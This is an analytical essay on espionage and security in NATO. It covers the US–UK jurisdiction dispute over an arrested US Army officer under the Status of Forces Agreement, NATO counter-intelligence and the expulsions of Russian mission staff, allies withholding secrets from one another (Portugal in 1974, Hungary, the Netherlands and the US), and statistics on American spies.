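Both the United States and Britain could claim jurisdiction over Tyner. A 1951 treaty, reproduced in full in the Government of Canada's *Status of Forces Agreement*, governs their claims. It covers the armed forces that one NATO member sends to another, and it calls the country that sends them the sending state (here the United States) and the host the receiving state (here Britain). A separate protocol extends the treaty to NATO's military headquarters.

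Article VII deals with crime. It lets the host prosecute visiting service members for offences committed on its territory under its own law. It also lets the sending state's military authorities apply their own criminal law there to anyone subject to their military law. An act that breaks the law of only one of the two countries is a matter for that country alone. If it breaks both, as theft or espionage usually does, one of them has a primary right, meaning that it may choose first whether to prosecute. The rules would apply to an American officer in England as follows:

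| The alleged offence | Who may try the officer |
|---|---|
| Breaks only American law | The United States alone |
| Breaks only British law | Britain alone |
| Breaks both laws and is solely against American security or property, or solely against another member of the American force or a dependant | The United States first |
| Breaks both laws and arises from performing official duty | The United States first |
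| Breaks both laws in any other way | Britain first |

British police had arrested Tyner under a British law and expected to charge him, while American officials expected to try him under American military law. The dispute was therefore about which country had the primary right to try him.

The original plan was for Britain to try the lieutenant colonel first. Nieberg (2026), in *Army lieutenant colonel arrested in UK over allegedly spying for Russia*, reports that an American trial under military law might have followed. The treaty allows this because it bars a second country from trying someone again for the same offence only "within the same territory", which would not stop an American court in the United States. The American military could also punish him for breaches of discipline arising from the same conduct.

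On Sunday 15 November American officials asked Britain to hand Tyner over, saying the treaty gave them primary jurisdiction. An Army official told Nieberg the next day that the question of who would charge him first had "gotten a lot squishier". Nieberg does not give the American legal argument, but it presumably rested on the rule about offences solely against American security, since passing secrets to Russia can hardly count as performing an official duty.

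That claim was good if Tyner was offering only American papers. If the papers included NATO or British material, the offence also harmed other states, and Britain should have had the first choice of whether to prosecute. The treaty defines a security offence as one against a particular state, such as treason, espionage or a breach of that state's official secrets laws. It has no category for an offence against the alliance, although the secrets in a NATO headquarters belong to many countries.

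Britain could also have waived its right. Article VII requires a state with the primary right to give "sympathetic consideration" to the other state's request for a waiver when that state considers it particularly important. Britain would have had to consider such a request seriously but could have refused it.

On 17 November British authorities transferred Tyner to American military custody after consulting the attorney general, according to Reuters' *UK hands US Army officer to US military in espionage probe*. Police said they had acted under existing international protocols, but did not make clear whether Britain had accepted the American claim to jurisdiction or waived its own. The difference could matter in later cases, because Britain could refuse a waiver next time, whereas accepting the claim would suggest that spying inside a multinational headquarters can be an offence against the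 spy's own country alone.

Reports of the handover did not mention any American charges, and Tyner remains a suspect. He could face a court-martial or a civilian trial. Nieberg notes that active-duty service members accused of espionage typically go before federal civilian judges, as Sergeant Korbein Schultz, an intelligence analyst, did in 2025. Schultz pleaded guilty to selling military secrets and was sentenced to a little more than seven years in prison. But Article VII gives the sending state's rights in the host country to its military authorities, which fits less well with an immediate transfer to civilian prosecutors.

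### What depends on the choice of court

Which country tries a suspect can make a large difference to the charges and the sentence, as a case unrelated to espionage shows. An American military court in England tried Captain Jacob Wulfson, a US fighter pilot, after a British academic accused him of drugging, strangling and raping her in Cambridge. The court convicted him of strangulation and disobeying an order, and sentenced him to six months' confinement and dismissal. The barrister Bolt, in *Expeditionary justice*, estimates that a British military court would have imposed about 36 months, and thinks prosecutors there would have brought more serious charges.

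Under Article VII, Britain should have had the primary right to try that case, because the alleged victim was a British civilian and the pilot was off duty. Bolt points out that the first police force the alleged victim contacted on the record was American, which may explain why British prosecutors never received the case. In practice, the country whose police open the file may end up trying the case, even when the treaty gives another country priority.

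Bolt defends the general principle that armies take their courts with them. Soldiers can then expect the same law wherever they serve, and British troops benefit from the same rule abroad. In espionage cases, the sending state can also reasonably argue that its courts and prosecutors are better placed to handle its own secrets. When Italy tried Biot, the judges could not look at the NATO papers he had photographed.

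The argument for trying a spy in the host country is that the sending state cleared and employed the suspect, so a trial could embarrass it by exposing its officials' mistakes. A British trial of Tyner would have let another ally's court examine the evidence first. The other countries at the headquarters had no formal say, because Article VII gives jurisdiction only to the sending and receiving states.

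### Why NATO cannot do it

NATO has no courts, and Article VII of the NATO Status of Forces Agreement gives it no power to arrest or prosecute anyone. A commander can take away a suspect's pass and call the authorities. NATO then depends on the host state and the sending state, which the agreement requires to help each other with arrests, evidence and the handover of suspects.

The civilian headquarters in Brussels is covered by the Ottawa Agreement, which the Italian judges applied in Biot's case. The agreement does not apply to military headquarters such as SHAPE. Justice Canada's *Privileges and Immunities (North Atlantic Treaty Organisation) Act* (1985) reproduces its text, under which nobody may search the organisation's premises without its consent. If Belgian police suspected the invented British analyst of copying the Norwegian paragraphs for Russia, they would need NATO's consent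 to search her desk in Brussels.

She would also have immunity for acts done in her official capacity and within the limits of her authority. Copying secrets for Russia would fall outside those limits. If a dispute arose, NATO would have the right and the duty to waive her immunity when it impeded justice and NATO's interests did not require keeping it. This rule seems workable for staff, because an organisation has little reason to protect someone who stole its secrets.

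The rule is much weaker for the national delegations, the diplomats who represent each member at NATO. Ambassadors and agreed members of their staffs have diplomatic immunity, which only their own government can waive. That government must do so when it believes that immunity would impede justice and a waiver would do no harm. Belgium could require a suspected diplomat to leave the country but could not try them without their government's agreement. A member state that wanted to protect one of its diplomats could therefore keep the case out of a Belgian court, even if the stolen papers came from the other 31 members.

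### What the other allies learn

How much the public learned depended on which state held the suspect. The US Army confirmed Tyner's name within three days (Sampson, 2026, *US Army names officer held on 'allegations of espionage'*). Belgian prosecutors withheld the intern's name and the country she was suspected of helping. NATO members exchange intelligence about spies, so governments may have told each other much more in private. But the treaty does not require the state that tries a suspect to give the others a full account.

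Article VII requires the host and the sending state to notify each other of the outcome of cases that both could have tried. The United States would therefore have to tell Britain what happened to Tyner. An officer from a third country at the same headquarters, whose personnel file Tyner might have handled, would depend on one of those two governments to pass on the news.

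## Counter-intelligence at NATO and the expulsion of Russian mission officers

Counter-intelligence is the part of security work that detects and obstructs spies, including any who have passed vetting. NATO has one counter-intelligence staff for its civilian headquarters and another for its military commands. Both depend on national services for surveillance and arrests. From 2009 NATO also acted against suspected intelligence officers in Russia's mission to the alliance, and it kept reducing the mission until Moscow closed it.

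### Investigators on loan from their governments

NATO's *Officer, Counter Intelligence* (2013), a vacancy notice, sets out the duties of an officer in the security intelligence branch of the NATO Office of Security. The officer investigates possible leaks of classified papers and espionage that affects NATO or its staff, including espionage through computers. The officer also warns staff about foreign recruiters and keeps in contact with member countries' security services and police.

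NATO reserved the post "for political reasons" for someone on secondment from a member state's civilian security or intelligence service. The officer serves three years and can stay up to three more only if the national authority agrees. An investigator who expects to return to a career at home may hesitate to embarrass the home government, for example by finding that it cleared a spy. Secondment also helps, because services probably talk more freely to one of their own than to an outsider.

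Suppose the hypothetical British analyst began asking for papers unrelated to her job. The officer could look into what she had seen and ask London for help. The Belgian services would decide, under Belgian law, whether to follow her home or tap her phone.

In 2013 the Office was a separate division. At a summit in Warsaw in July 2016, NATO's leaders agreed to combine it with the alliance's civilian and military intelligence analysts, and the resulting Joint Intelligence and Security Division started work in early 2017 with about 270 people. The division's first head, who had seen Germany's BND merge its own civilian and military staff a decade earlier, reported that the new division was producing about 25 per cent more intelligence than the year before, and he hoped for closer work between intelligence and counter-intelligence (NATO, 2017).

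The 25 per cent figure measures output, so it cannot show whether NATO became better at finding spies. His hope was reasonable, since an analyst who studies the Russian services may recognise a name that a security officer would not. But member states still decided what to tell the division about foreign spies.

### The American unit at SHAPE

According to Mader's *Diplomat soldiers* (2017), SHAPE has had a counter-intelligence unit since January 1951, but writers on the alliance consistently overlook it. The unit is now Allied Command Counterintelligence, whose core is the US Army's 650th Military Intelligence Group at Mons.

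The U.S. Army's late-1990s draft manual *Strategic, Departmental, and Operational IEW Operations* describes how the unit worked then. As the 650th Group it protected American personnel, and under a NATO name it served the alliance's whole European command. An American colonel led it, and it had offices in six countries. Its staff searched rooms for hidden microphones, ran a programme for reporting suspected espionage and investigated suspects, usually with an allied service. The unit covered the Allied Rapid Reaction Corps, which was then based in Germany. Brandon Tyner was serving with that corps when British police arrested him in 2026.

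The manual calls counter-intelligence within NATO "a national responsibility". If a suspect came from another member state, the unit had to inform that state quickly. A joint investigation had to comply with NATO's directive, American law, the partner service's national rules and the host country's law. The manual describes this as the greatest difficulty in such work.

The unit could do more about Americans. It made vetting enquiries about American personnel posted to NATO in Europe, so the United States had investigators close to where its people lived and worked. Few small members could afford an equivalent.

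The unit's American leadership also made cooperation harder. The manual identifies "nationalistic parochialism" as a problem in counter-intelligence and recommends constant contact with allied services to overcome it. But allies had good reason to be cautious. Germany, for example, discovered that the CIA had been paying a BND employee for secrets. A German officer who suspected a colleague might well wonder where an American-led unit would send the name.

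### Belgium's part

Belgium hosts both NATO headquarters, so its services have to watch foreign intelligence officers who work near them. *North Atlantic Treaty Organization Office of Security* (O'Malley, 1982), a letter from an FBI official to the CIA, relays the Office's complaints that Belgium's civilian security service was "severely undermanned", was busy with quarrels between the country's language communities, and treated its duties towards NATO as secondary.

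This is one side's account, and the Belgians had no chance to reply. But Rainer Rupp was taking papers home from NATO's Brussels headquarters at the time, and Ursel Lorenzen had fled the city three years earlier. Better surveillance might not have caught either of them, but it would have made meeting a handler in Belgium riskier.

EUobserver reported on a more recent complaint, an internal file that accused the same service's counter-espionage chief of restricting the Russia section to subjects connected with the Russian embassy. The accusation is unproven, but if it is accurate, the section would have been badly placed to notice an officer like Sergei Yakovlev, who handled Herman Simm while posing as a Portuguese businessman and stayed away from embassies.

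### Why a mission was useful to spies

Russia had a diplomatic mission to NATO, separate from its embassy to Belgium. It was once one of the biggest national delegations at NATO, according to The Moscow Times' *NATO expels seven Russian diplomats, limits size of mission*. A diplomatic post gave an intelligence officer a normal reason to meet NATO officials, and immunity from arrest. A headquarters pass did not give access to the offices that store classified papers, but it let an officer find out who worked on what, and who was lonely, resentful or short of money.

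Until April 2014 the Russian mission had what NATO called "extensive access" to the alliance's headquarters. After Russia seized Crimea, NATO let only the ambassador, his deputy and two support staff enter without an escort. Other members of the mission needed an appointment and an escort. NATO said this was still more access than any Russian ministry had ever given NATO's staff in Moscow.

NATO's powers over such a mission are narrow. It can withdraw a person's accreditation, refuse a new one or limit the number of posts. It cannot make anyone leave Belgium, although newspapers usually write that NATO "expelled" the Russians. Under an agreement that NATO members signed in 1994, the host country grants diplomatic immunity to missions from non-member states, and only the host can order a diplomat out. When NATO acted in 2018, Belgium promised to "faithfully implement" its decisions (Belgian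 Prime Minister's office, *Skripal affair*, 2018). This cooperation is reliable as long as Belgium agrees with its allies, but a host that wanted good relations with the other state could obstruct NATO's decisions.

### From fifty posts to none

Russia's mission to NATO had about 50 members in 2009. On 29 April NATO withdrew the accreditation of Viktor Kochukov, who ran the mission's political desk, and Vasily Chizhov, an attaché, in response to the Simm case. The Jamestown Foundation's *NATO Expels Two Russian Diplomats* (2009) notes that NATO and Russia had formally resumed contacts that day, eight months after breaking them off over the war in Georgia. The Russian foreign ministry complained of "an absolutely trumped up pretext", according to DW's *Spying scandal* (2009). A week later Russia expelled two Canadians who worked for NATO's information office in Moscow.

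Neither Kochukov nor Chizhov was one of Simm's two known handlers. Expelling them punished Russia for Simm's spying but did not break up the network that had run him.

In April 2015 NATO limited every partner country's mission to 30 people, with nine months to comply. NATO described the limit as a practical measure for all 41 partners, citing the need to house them in its new headquarters. Western officials told the press that the limit was a response to a confidential assessment, in which a committee of the members' intelligence services had concluded that there were spies in the Russian delegation. The Atlantic Council's *NATO Reduces Size of Russian Delegation After Internal Reports of Espionage* reproduces that press report. Both explanations may be true, but Russia seems to have been the only partner above the limit.

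It is unclear how much the limit hurt Russia. According to Fox News' *NATO reportedly expels dozens of alleged Russian spies from Brussels headquarters*, Moscow counted 37 accredited staff and a diplomat from a NATO country counted 61, so Russia had to give up either seven people or 31. Russia could choose whom to keep, so it could send home ordinary diplomats and leave its intelligence officers in place.

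In March 2018 a nerve agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian double agent, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. Western governments blamed Russia, which denied responsibility, and more than 25 countries expelled over 140 Russian officials. On 27 March Jens Stoltenberg, then NATO's Secretary General, withdrew the accreditation of seven staff at Russia's mission to NATO and refused three pending requests. The North Atlantic Council also lowered the limit on the mission's size to 20 people. Belgium separately expelled one diplomat from Russia's embassy in Belgium.

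Stoltenberg told reporters that Russia would have "a reduced capability to do intelligence work", according to NATO's transcript. One reporter objected that NATO had already cut the mission after Crimea without any improvement in Russia's behaviour. Stoltenberg answered that Russia had underestimated the allies' unity and was facing consequences. That is a fair defence of the expulsions as a diplomatic signal, but not evidence that they kept spies away from the headquarters.

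The next expulsion suggests that they had not. On 6 October 2021 NATO withdrew the accreditation of eight people it called "undeclared Russian intelligence officers", meaning that they had posed as ordinary diplomats. It also abolished two other posts, which left ten, according to CNN's *NATO expels 8 members of Russian mission in Brussels* (2021). NATO published no evidence against the eight, but if it was right, Russia had given spies two-fifths of the 20 posts it had been allowed since 2018.

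Twelve days later Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, suspended Russia's mission to NATO. The Associated Press' *Russia suspends its mission to NATO, foreign minister says* (2021) quotes him as saying that NATO had left "practically no conditions for elementary diplomatic work". He also withdrew the accreditation of NATO's military liaison officers in Moscow and ended the work of its information office, which NATO closed on 29 October, according to RUSI's *Russia-NATO relations*. Both sides therefore lost a channel for talks four months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

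An alliance can remove spies from a foreign mission by expelling named officers or by cutting the number of posts. Expelling named officers removes the right people, but it shows Russia whom NATO has identified and forces Russia to send new officers whom nobody yet recognises. Cutting posts requires no evidence and reveals nothing, but it lets Russia decide who leaves. In both 2018 and 2021 NATO used the two methods together, which stopped Russia from simply replacing the people it had lost.

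### The expulsions across Europe

Russian intelligence officers remained in Belgium after the mission closed. In March 2022, a month after Russia invaded Ukraine, Belgium expelled 21 diplomats from the Russian embassy in Brussels and the consulate in Antwerp for espionage and spreading Russian influence, according to Belga News Agency's *Belgium expels 21 Russian diplomats for espionage*. That was more people than NATO had removed by name in 2009, 2018 and 2021 combined. NATO could not have expelled them, because Belgium had accredited them. Italy was likewise responsible for Dmitry Ostroukhov, the embassy diplomat who collected Walter Biot's memory card in Rome.

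Other countries expelled Russian officials at the same time. In a November 2022 speech reported by Reuters, Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's domestic security service, MI5, said Europe had expelled more than 600 that year, over 400 of them suspected spies. He called this the "most significant strategic blow" against the Russian services in recent European history. Two years later he put the total at more than 750, "a great majority of them spies", according to Khaleej Times' *MI5 spy chief details security threats facing UK*. Britain and its allies also refused diplomatic visas to people they considered spies. This matters as much as the expulsions, because Russia could otherwise have refilled the posts.

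McCallum's claim that the expulsions hurt Russian intelligence is believable, although he had an interest in presenting a policy that Britain supported as a success, and outsiders cannot check which of those expelled were spies. A service that loses hundreds of officers with immunity and local contacts cannot rebuild its networks quickly, and some of its agents will have lost the officer they used to meet.

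### How recruitment changed after 2022

Russia turned to people without diplomatic cover. In 2024 McCallum described private intelligence operatives and criminals, from Britain and elsewhere, doing the Russian state's "dirty work". Espreso's *MI5 chief says Russian intelligence is recruiting criminals to create chaos* (2024) also mentions third-country nationals (people who are neither Russian nor citizens of the country where they operate). techUK's *MI5 Director General issues latest threat update*, summarizing his 2025 speech, describes Russian-based figures recruiting such helpers through social media for work in Britain and elsewhere in Europe.

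In the same speech McCallum said the number of people under investigation for activity on behalf of hostile states had risen by 35 per cent, according to The Algemeiner's *UK Facing Growing Threat From Russia, Iran, and Terrorists, MI5 Chief Says* (2025). The figure covers China and Iran as well as Russia. The increase may partly reflect greater effort by MI5, and hired helpers are probably easier to detect than trained officers.

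Police can arrest and prosecute a hired criminal, whereas they could only watch a diplomat and ask the government to expel him. However, a security service knows who works at an embassy and can follow them, but it has no list of the people who have answered an online message offering money.

Most of these helpers are a poor replacement for a handler at NATO. They can follow an officer or photograph a base, but they have no access to classified papers, and few could manage a cleared official for years. That still takes a trained intelligence officer whom the official trusts. The intelligence officer can make contact online and meet the official in a third country.

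Christos Flessas, the Greek colonel arrested in February 2026, described an approach of this kind, which began on LinkedIn and continued abroad. But he was allegedly spying for China, which had not lost hundreds of diplomats in Europe, so the expulsions cannot explain why his recruiters worked this way. Spies also met their handlers abroad long before 2022, as the Simm case showed. The expulsions probably made Russia rely more on methods that it and others were already using.

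This makes NATO's own counter-intelligence officers more dependent on what staff tell them. They could once restrict a Russian diplomat's pass or record whom he visited in the building, but they cannot see a message to an official's private phone or a conversation on holiday. The briefings that the 2013 vacancy notice listed among an officer's routine duties have therefore become one of the few ways they can learn of an approach before any papers are lost.

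## Allies that were shown less, from Portugal in 1974 to 2026

NATO members accept one another's clearances but are not obliged to share any particular secret. A government that doubts an ally can send it less, which protects the government's secrets even when the ally's vetting has failed. This often goes unnoticed, because an ally that receives a shortened paper may not know it was shortened.

### How a government holds information back

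Suppose that Norway, which supplied two paragraphs to the invented NATO SECRET paper on North Sea cables, came to suspect that another member's government was passing papers to Russia. Originator control would let Norway refuse to release the paragraphs to that government. But sending the paper to every ally except one would reveal the suspicion to the whole alliance. Norway would more likely leave the paragraphs out and share their contents with a few trusted allies. The British analyst would then see no sign that anything was missing from the paper.

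Some information never enters general circulation. The United States and Britain share information about their nuclear weapons with NATO under a separate 1964 agreement. Papers containing it carry the extra marking ATOMAL, and a reader needs specific authorisation and a briefing as well as the right grade of clearance. Signals intelligence, obtained by intercepting communications, also has its own access rules, because the target may change its codes as soon as it learns of the interception. Mutual recognition does not extend to these categories, because even a Cosmic Top Secret clearance does not by itself give access to them.

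States also share intelligence through groups they choose themselves. The best known is the Five Eyes, a partnership between Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. It excludes 29 NATO allies, since Australia and New Zealand are not in NATO and only the other three members are.

The informal ways to show an ally less are small groups, messages between two governments, and oral briefings. Oral briefings leave no paper to photograph, but this gives only partial protection. Herman Simm, the Russian agent who ran Estonia's clearance system, passed on some of what he knew by word of mouth.

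### Whom the ally distrusts

Clearance addresses doubt about an official, but not doubt about a security service or a government. When Italy found that Walter Biot was photographing NATO papers, the Italian state was still on the alliance's side, so it could arrest him and take away his access.

If a hostile service has penetrated the body that does a country's vetting, the clearances that body grants are in doubt. Estonia's allies faced this problem after they learned about Simm, and Britain and the United States feared something similar in France before the surveys of 1952. Until the government repairs its vetting body, its allies have little choice but to send it fewer secrets.

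Vetting does not protect NATO from a member government that is disloyal to the alliance, because investigators check whether officials are loyal to the state that employs them. If that state's leaders order NATO's plans to be given to Russia, a loyal official will obey. The leaders may also see the plans without a clearance, because NATO lets national law decide whether ministers need one.

From outside, it can be hard to tell whether an ally has an infiltrated ministry or its whole government is being lost. In November 1974, seven months after a revolution in Portugal, the Portuguese president's chief of staff gave an American diplomat a copy of a proposed agreement between Portugal and the Soviet Union. He also asked for a direct channel to Washington, and said that the foreign ministry was unreliable because communists had infiltrated it. American leaders, however, feared that they were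 losing the whole government.

### Portugal and nuclear planning

Portugal was a dictatorship under António Salazar when it helped found NATO. The governments that followed the revolution of 25 April 1974 included Communists, among them the party's leader, Álvaro Cunhal, as minister without portfolio. *Relações de Portugal com a NATO entre 1974 e 1976* (Direito, 2017) describes the tension this created with the United States. In September the president, General António de Spínola, resigned, and the US government concluded that Portugal was moving to the left. When his successor, General Francisco Costa Gomes, visited Washington on 18 October, President Ford told him that the United States could not accept Communists inside NATO.

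The immediate problem was that the Nuclear Planning Group, in which defence ministers discuss the alliance's nuclear weapons, was due to meet in Rome on 7 November. Portugal's prime minister, Vasco Gonçalves, whom many in Washington distrusted, was also its defence minister.

*Um envolvimento de "baixa intensidade"*, a Portuguese study based largely on American telegrams, reports that Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, told his staff on 22 October that he opposed Portugal's participation. An aide said that the European allies agreed, but that some would rather postpone the meeting until after Portugal's elections. Two days later Kissinger asked the West German foreign minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, to support a postponement.

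On 28 October Kissinger sent Costa Gomes an oral message through the embassy in Lisbon, asking him to withdraw Portugal from the group on his own initiative. Kissinger pointed to Cunhal's place in the cabinet and to a recent inquiry into NATO security, which had recommended that Portugal stay out of the group's work and see no documents about nuclear weapons. By 2 November Costa Gomes had agreed. He said he wanted to avoid embarrassing "our American friends" and other members.

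Officially, then, Portugal left the committee by its own choice. But in a 1975 State Department memorandum, *Telegram 61177/Tosec 726 From the Department of State to the Consulate in Jerusalem*, Kissinger's advisers wrote that NATO, "at US initiative", had deprived Portugal of Cosmic and nuclear-related material, so the limit went beyond one committee. *A Revolucao Portuguesa no WikiLeaks*, an article on other American cables, also mentions concern in Canada and Europe.

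The security argument was reasonable, because the Portuguese Communist Party was close to Moscow and nuclear plans lose much of their value once an opponent has read them. But Kissinger's message, as summarised in the Portuguese study, did not allege a leak, and his letter to Genscher said that his concern went beyond protecting NATO's information. He wanted to discourage Portugal's leaders from thinking they could keep Communists in government without penalty, and he feared that other allies with large Communist parties would follow their example.

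Kissinger also offered to consider economic help if Portugal stayed aligned with the West, and in December Congress approved a loan of 20 million dollars and 5 million in grants. Access to the nuclear papers thus became one of several means of influencing Portuguese politics. This made the security judgement harder to trust, because Washington had a political reason to reach it.

In March 1975, after a failed right-wing coup had strengthened the left, Kissinger's advisers considered what would happen if a radical Portugal wanted to remain a full member. They expected the allies to exclude it from more planning and intelligence work over time. They also foresaw costs:

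- Portugal might obstruct the alliance's work, leak what the Council discussed, or leave.
- The allies would have to judge a member by its internal politics, which the advisers called a "new and uncomfortable role".
- Informal subgroups and partial exclusions would multiply and weaken NATO's institutions, a process that the advisers traced back to France's withdrawal from the military side of the alliance.

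The same memorandum recommended starting such a subgroup. It proposed that the American ambassador to NATO discuss Portugal with Britain, France and West Germany, and perhaps also with Italy, the Secretary General and the longest-serving ambassador.

On 27 March Kissinger asked Ford, "What do we do if this kind of government wants to stay in NATO?" and suggested that the allies would probably have to drive Portugal out, according to the State Department's *Portugal, 1973–1976*, a collection of document summaries.

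They never had to. In September 1975 a new Portuguese government took office, which the American embassy called "a stinging defeat for the Communists". Later State Department summaries record that the Socialists won the most seats in the April 1976 elections and that their leader, Mário Soares, became prime minister in July.

Withholding papers probably did little to bring this about. The United States was also paying for covert political action in Portugal, and European socialist parties were helping Soares. Direito credits European governments with moving Washington away from its pessimism, and thinks American interest in an air base in the Azores held it back from more extreme steps. He worked mainly from American documents because the Portuguese diplomatic archive had not given him permission to use its files. The record therefore contains much more evidence of what Washington wanted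 than of what Portuguese officers could no longer read.

### Hungary and Slovakia

No comparable record exists for Hungary, although the doubts about it were at least as public. Under Viktor Orbán, Hungary refused to arm Ukraine after Russia's 2022 invasion. TASS, the Russian state news agency, reported that Orbán and NATO's Secretary General agreed in 2024 that Hungary could stay out of the alliance's missions outside NATO territory, including its work on delivering arms to Ukraine and training Ukrainian soldiers. Because a country that takes no part in a mission has little need to see its papers, the allies could have sent Hungary less without accusing it of anything.

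CafeF's *Hungary khôi phục lòng tin của các đồng minh*, a Vietnamese article, summarises a Washington Post report alleging that Péter Szijjártó, then Hungary's foreign minister, regularly briefed his Russian counterpart, Sergei Lavrov, on European Union meetings. It also repeats reports that Hungarian intelligence officers, posted to Brussels as diplomats between 2013 and 2016, tried to obtain secrets from European Commission officials of Hungarian origin.

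These are allegations, and they concern the European Union rather than NATO. CafeF also reports that a NATO spokesperson said the alliance was not surprised. That remark needs better evidence, because NATO's spokespeople declined to discuss the Simm case or the appointment of Sándor Laborc, the Hungarian service chief with KGB training.

If the reports are true, the Hungarian government itself has other loyalties. A foreign minister who briefs Moscow and an intelligence officer who recruits in Brussels may both be doing what their government wants, in which case an investigation of their loyalty to Hungary would find nothing wrong.

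In April 2026 Péter Magyar's Tisza party won the election and ended Orbán's 16 years in power. *Noul Guvern al Ungariei se delimitează de Moscova* (Sfrijan, 2026) reports that the new defence minister, Romulusz Ruszin-Szendi, said Hungary had to rebuild its allies' trust. The new government apologised to several allies, including Finland, whose entry into NATO Orbán had delayed. Ruszin-Szendi also claimed that Russian intelligence had tried to come in "through the back door" after the change of course, but gave no details.

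This is close to an official admission that trust had been lost, though a new minister has an interest in making his predecessors look bad. He did not say that any ally had withheld intelligence. *Hungary's New Government is 'All in on NATO'* (West, 2026) reports that he told NATO colleagues "we are back" in June, and that "Hungary is back" had become a running motto by August.

Hungary's new government still refuses to send Ukraine lethal weapons or soldiers, so how allies treat it should help show why they shared less with the old one. If they now share fully, they were probably worried about where their information went. If they don't, they may have been punishing Hungary for its policy on Ukraine.

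Robert Fico, who returned as Slovakia's prime minister in October 2023, stopped donating weapons from army stocks to Ukraine and visited Vladimir Putin in Moscow in December 2024. He defends this as a sovereign foreign policy. An ally may reasonably be cautious with a government so friendly to Moscow, but openly announced policies are weak evidence that a government passes on secrets. In 2003 a Slovak commentator warned that doubts about vetting could leave the country partly isolated within NATO. Doubts about its foreign policy could do the same, and better vetting would not remove them.

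### Doubts about the United States

The United States pressed for Portugal's exclusion and led much of the criticism of candidates' vetting before the 2004 enlargement. Since 2025, some allies have begun to treat the United States with caution.

The clearest statement came from the Netherlands, where the heads of the civilian and military intelligence services announced in October 2025 that they would stop sharing certain information with American colleagues. They cited political interference and human rights, according to a Politico report relayed in January 2026 by European Pravda, a Ukrainian news site. They would instead look at closer cooperation with services in Britain, France, Germany, Poland and the Nordic countries.

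This is better evidence than anonymous diplomats have given about Hungary, because the people who control the information said it publicly. The Dutch restrictions do not amount to a break with the United States. In April 2026 Peter Reesink, the director of the military service, said that the relationship was still strong, while European services wanted to depend less on "unpredictable" politics in Washington (Reuters' *Europe should focus on own security as global threats mount*). Neither account specifies what kind of information the Dutch now withhold, or how much.

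The Dutch reasons also differ from Kissinger's about Portugal. He feared that secrets would reach Moscow, while the Dutch concerns about political interference and human rights are mainly about what the recipient itself might do with the information. For example, a report that identifies a suspect could lead to treatment that Dutch law would not allow, even if the American officer who receives it is entirely trustworthy.

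President Trump has repeatedly said that the United States should own Greenland, which is part of the Kingdom of Denmark. Denmark has good reason to show American planners how it would defend the island, because American forces are based there and would help. But the same plans would be useful to an American government that wanted to put pressure on Denmark. Security clearances could not remove that risk, because an American officer who passed the plans up his chain of command would be doing his job.

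The Dutch government that took shape in January 2026 wants a European version of the Five Eyes, built around a core of like-minded countries. Members could use it to share intelligence they no longer want to send to Washington. It would also leave some allies out, much as Kissinger's advisers predicted half a century earlier when they wrote about informal subgroups.

### When holding back is worth the cost

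The best argument for withholding secrets is that it protects them even when every other safeguard has failed, as happened in the Simm case. No improvement in Estonian vetting would have protected the larger allies' secrets as reliably as not sending them to Estonia.

Withholding secrets from an ally protects them, but it also keeps them from honest people there. An alliance plans on the assumption that its members know the same threats and one another's strengths. A government that never receives an assessment of the danger to its cables will not guard them properly, and the ally that withheld the assessment may suffer the damage. The papers on Biot's memory card listed what each member contributed to air surveillance. Withholding such papers from a member would reduce the number of possible leaks, but it would also make planning with that member harder.

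Withholding intelligence from an ally can help a spy there avoid detection. A warning from abroad led Greece to investigate Colonel Christos Flessas, and a foreign service that had stopped trusting Greek officials might not have passed it on. President Kennedy's handwritten warning to de Gaulle about Soviet agents in France was a sensible compromise because it reached one person through a restricted channel. Silence would have protected the source but left the Soviet agent Georges Pâques in place.

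Withholding intelligence is also riskier for a small ally than for the United States. A small ally has to consider that Washington might send less in return, and it may lose much of what it knows about Russia if that happens. This may explain why the Dutch services described a limited change and stressed how strong the relationship remained.

An ally that is shown less is poorly placed to object. It does not know which papers it has missed, so it cannot show that their absence caused harm, and it usually cannot answer the suspicion because nobody has stated it. A mistaken judgement can therefore last for years, and a government that did nothing wrong may grow resentful. Allies that announce their doubts avoid this, but they embarrass a partner whose cooperation they need and show adversaries that the alliance is divided.

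Portugal's exclusion was coercive, but it had advantages over quiet withholding. It covered identified material, and everyone involved knew the reason, so the allies could tell when that reason no longer applied. By July 1976 Portugal had a Socialist government without Communist ministers. Hungary's new ministers cannot ask the allies to lift a restriction that nobody has acknowledged. They can apologise and promise to be reliable, but they cannot compare what they then receive with what the other members receive.

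## What studies of convicted spies say about vetting

Rainer Rupp and Herman Simm are famous because they did serious damage for years, so their careers may be unusual. Researchers in the United States and Sweden have collected every case they could find in public sources to get a more general picture. Their figures help to show whether spies get past the first check or turn to spying after it.

### The American figures

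American authorities arrested eleven people for espionage in 1985. One of them, John Walker, had worked on the US Navy's coded communications and had been betraying them for 20 years. The Defense Department responded by founding a research centre on personnel security, which built a database of American spies. The centre's fourth report on them, *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), covers 209 people. Most of the details come from newspapers, books and court papers. The database includes some people who were never convicted, such as defectors and suspects who died before trial, if the evidence against them was clear.

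Herbig groups the 209 by when they began to spy:

| | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 68 | 74 | 67 |
| Held a clearance when they began | 51 | 50 | 37 |
| Aged 30 or over when they began | 42 | 33 | 56 |
| Volunteered | 34 | 47 | 39 |
| Spied mainly for money | 30 | 47 | 25 |
| Spied mainly out of loyalty to another country or cause | 15 | 13 | 24 |
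| Stopped before passing anything on | 6 | 29 | 19 |
| Spied for five years or more | 25 | 19 | 12 |

Two-thirds of the total, 138 people, held a clearance when they began spying, so their government had already investigated them and decided to trust them. The true share is probably slightly lower, because the database seems to count as cleared a few people who agreed to spy before they had a clearance. For example, Cuba recruited Marta Rita Velazquez in 1983, and she began her career as a government lawyer in 1989, but Herbig does not list her among those who lacked a clearance at the start.

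The ages of the spies in Herbig's tables give a rough idea of how long they had held a clearance before they began to spy, which the tables do not measure. More than half of those who began after 1989 were at least 40. Benjamin Bishop, a retired army officer working as a defence contractor in Hawaii, was 59 when he met the Chinese graduate student to whom he later gave secrets. In the 1980s, by contrast, many young servicemen tried to sell secrets, often without success.

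These figures suggest that few people join a service in order to spy and that most turn to it later. Herbig's account of how people begin is consistent with this. A problem such as debt or a failing marriage grows over months until espionage starts to look like a way out, and then one more setback prompts the person to act. That setback was a financial crisis for 16 people and a conflict at work or in private life for another 16. Both numbers are minimums, because published accounts often leave out such details.

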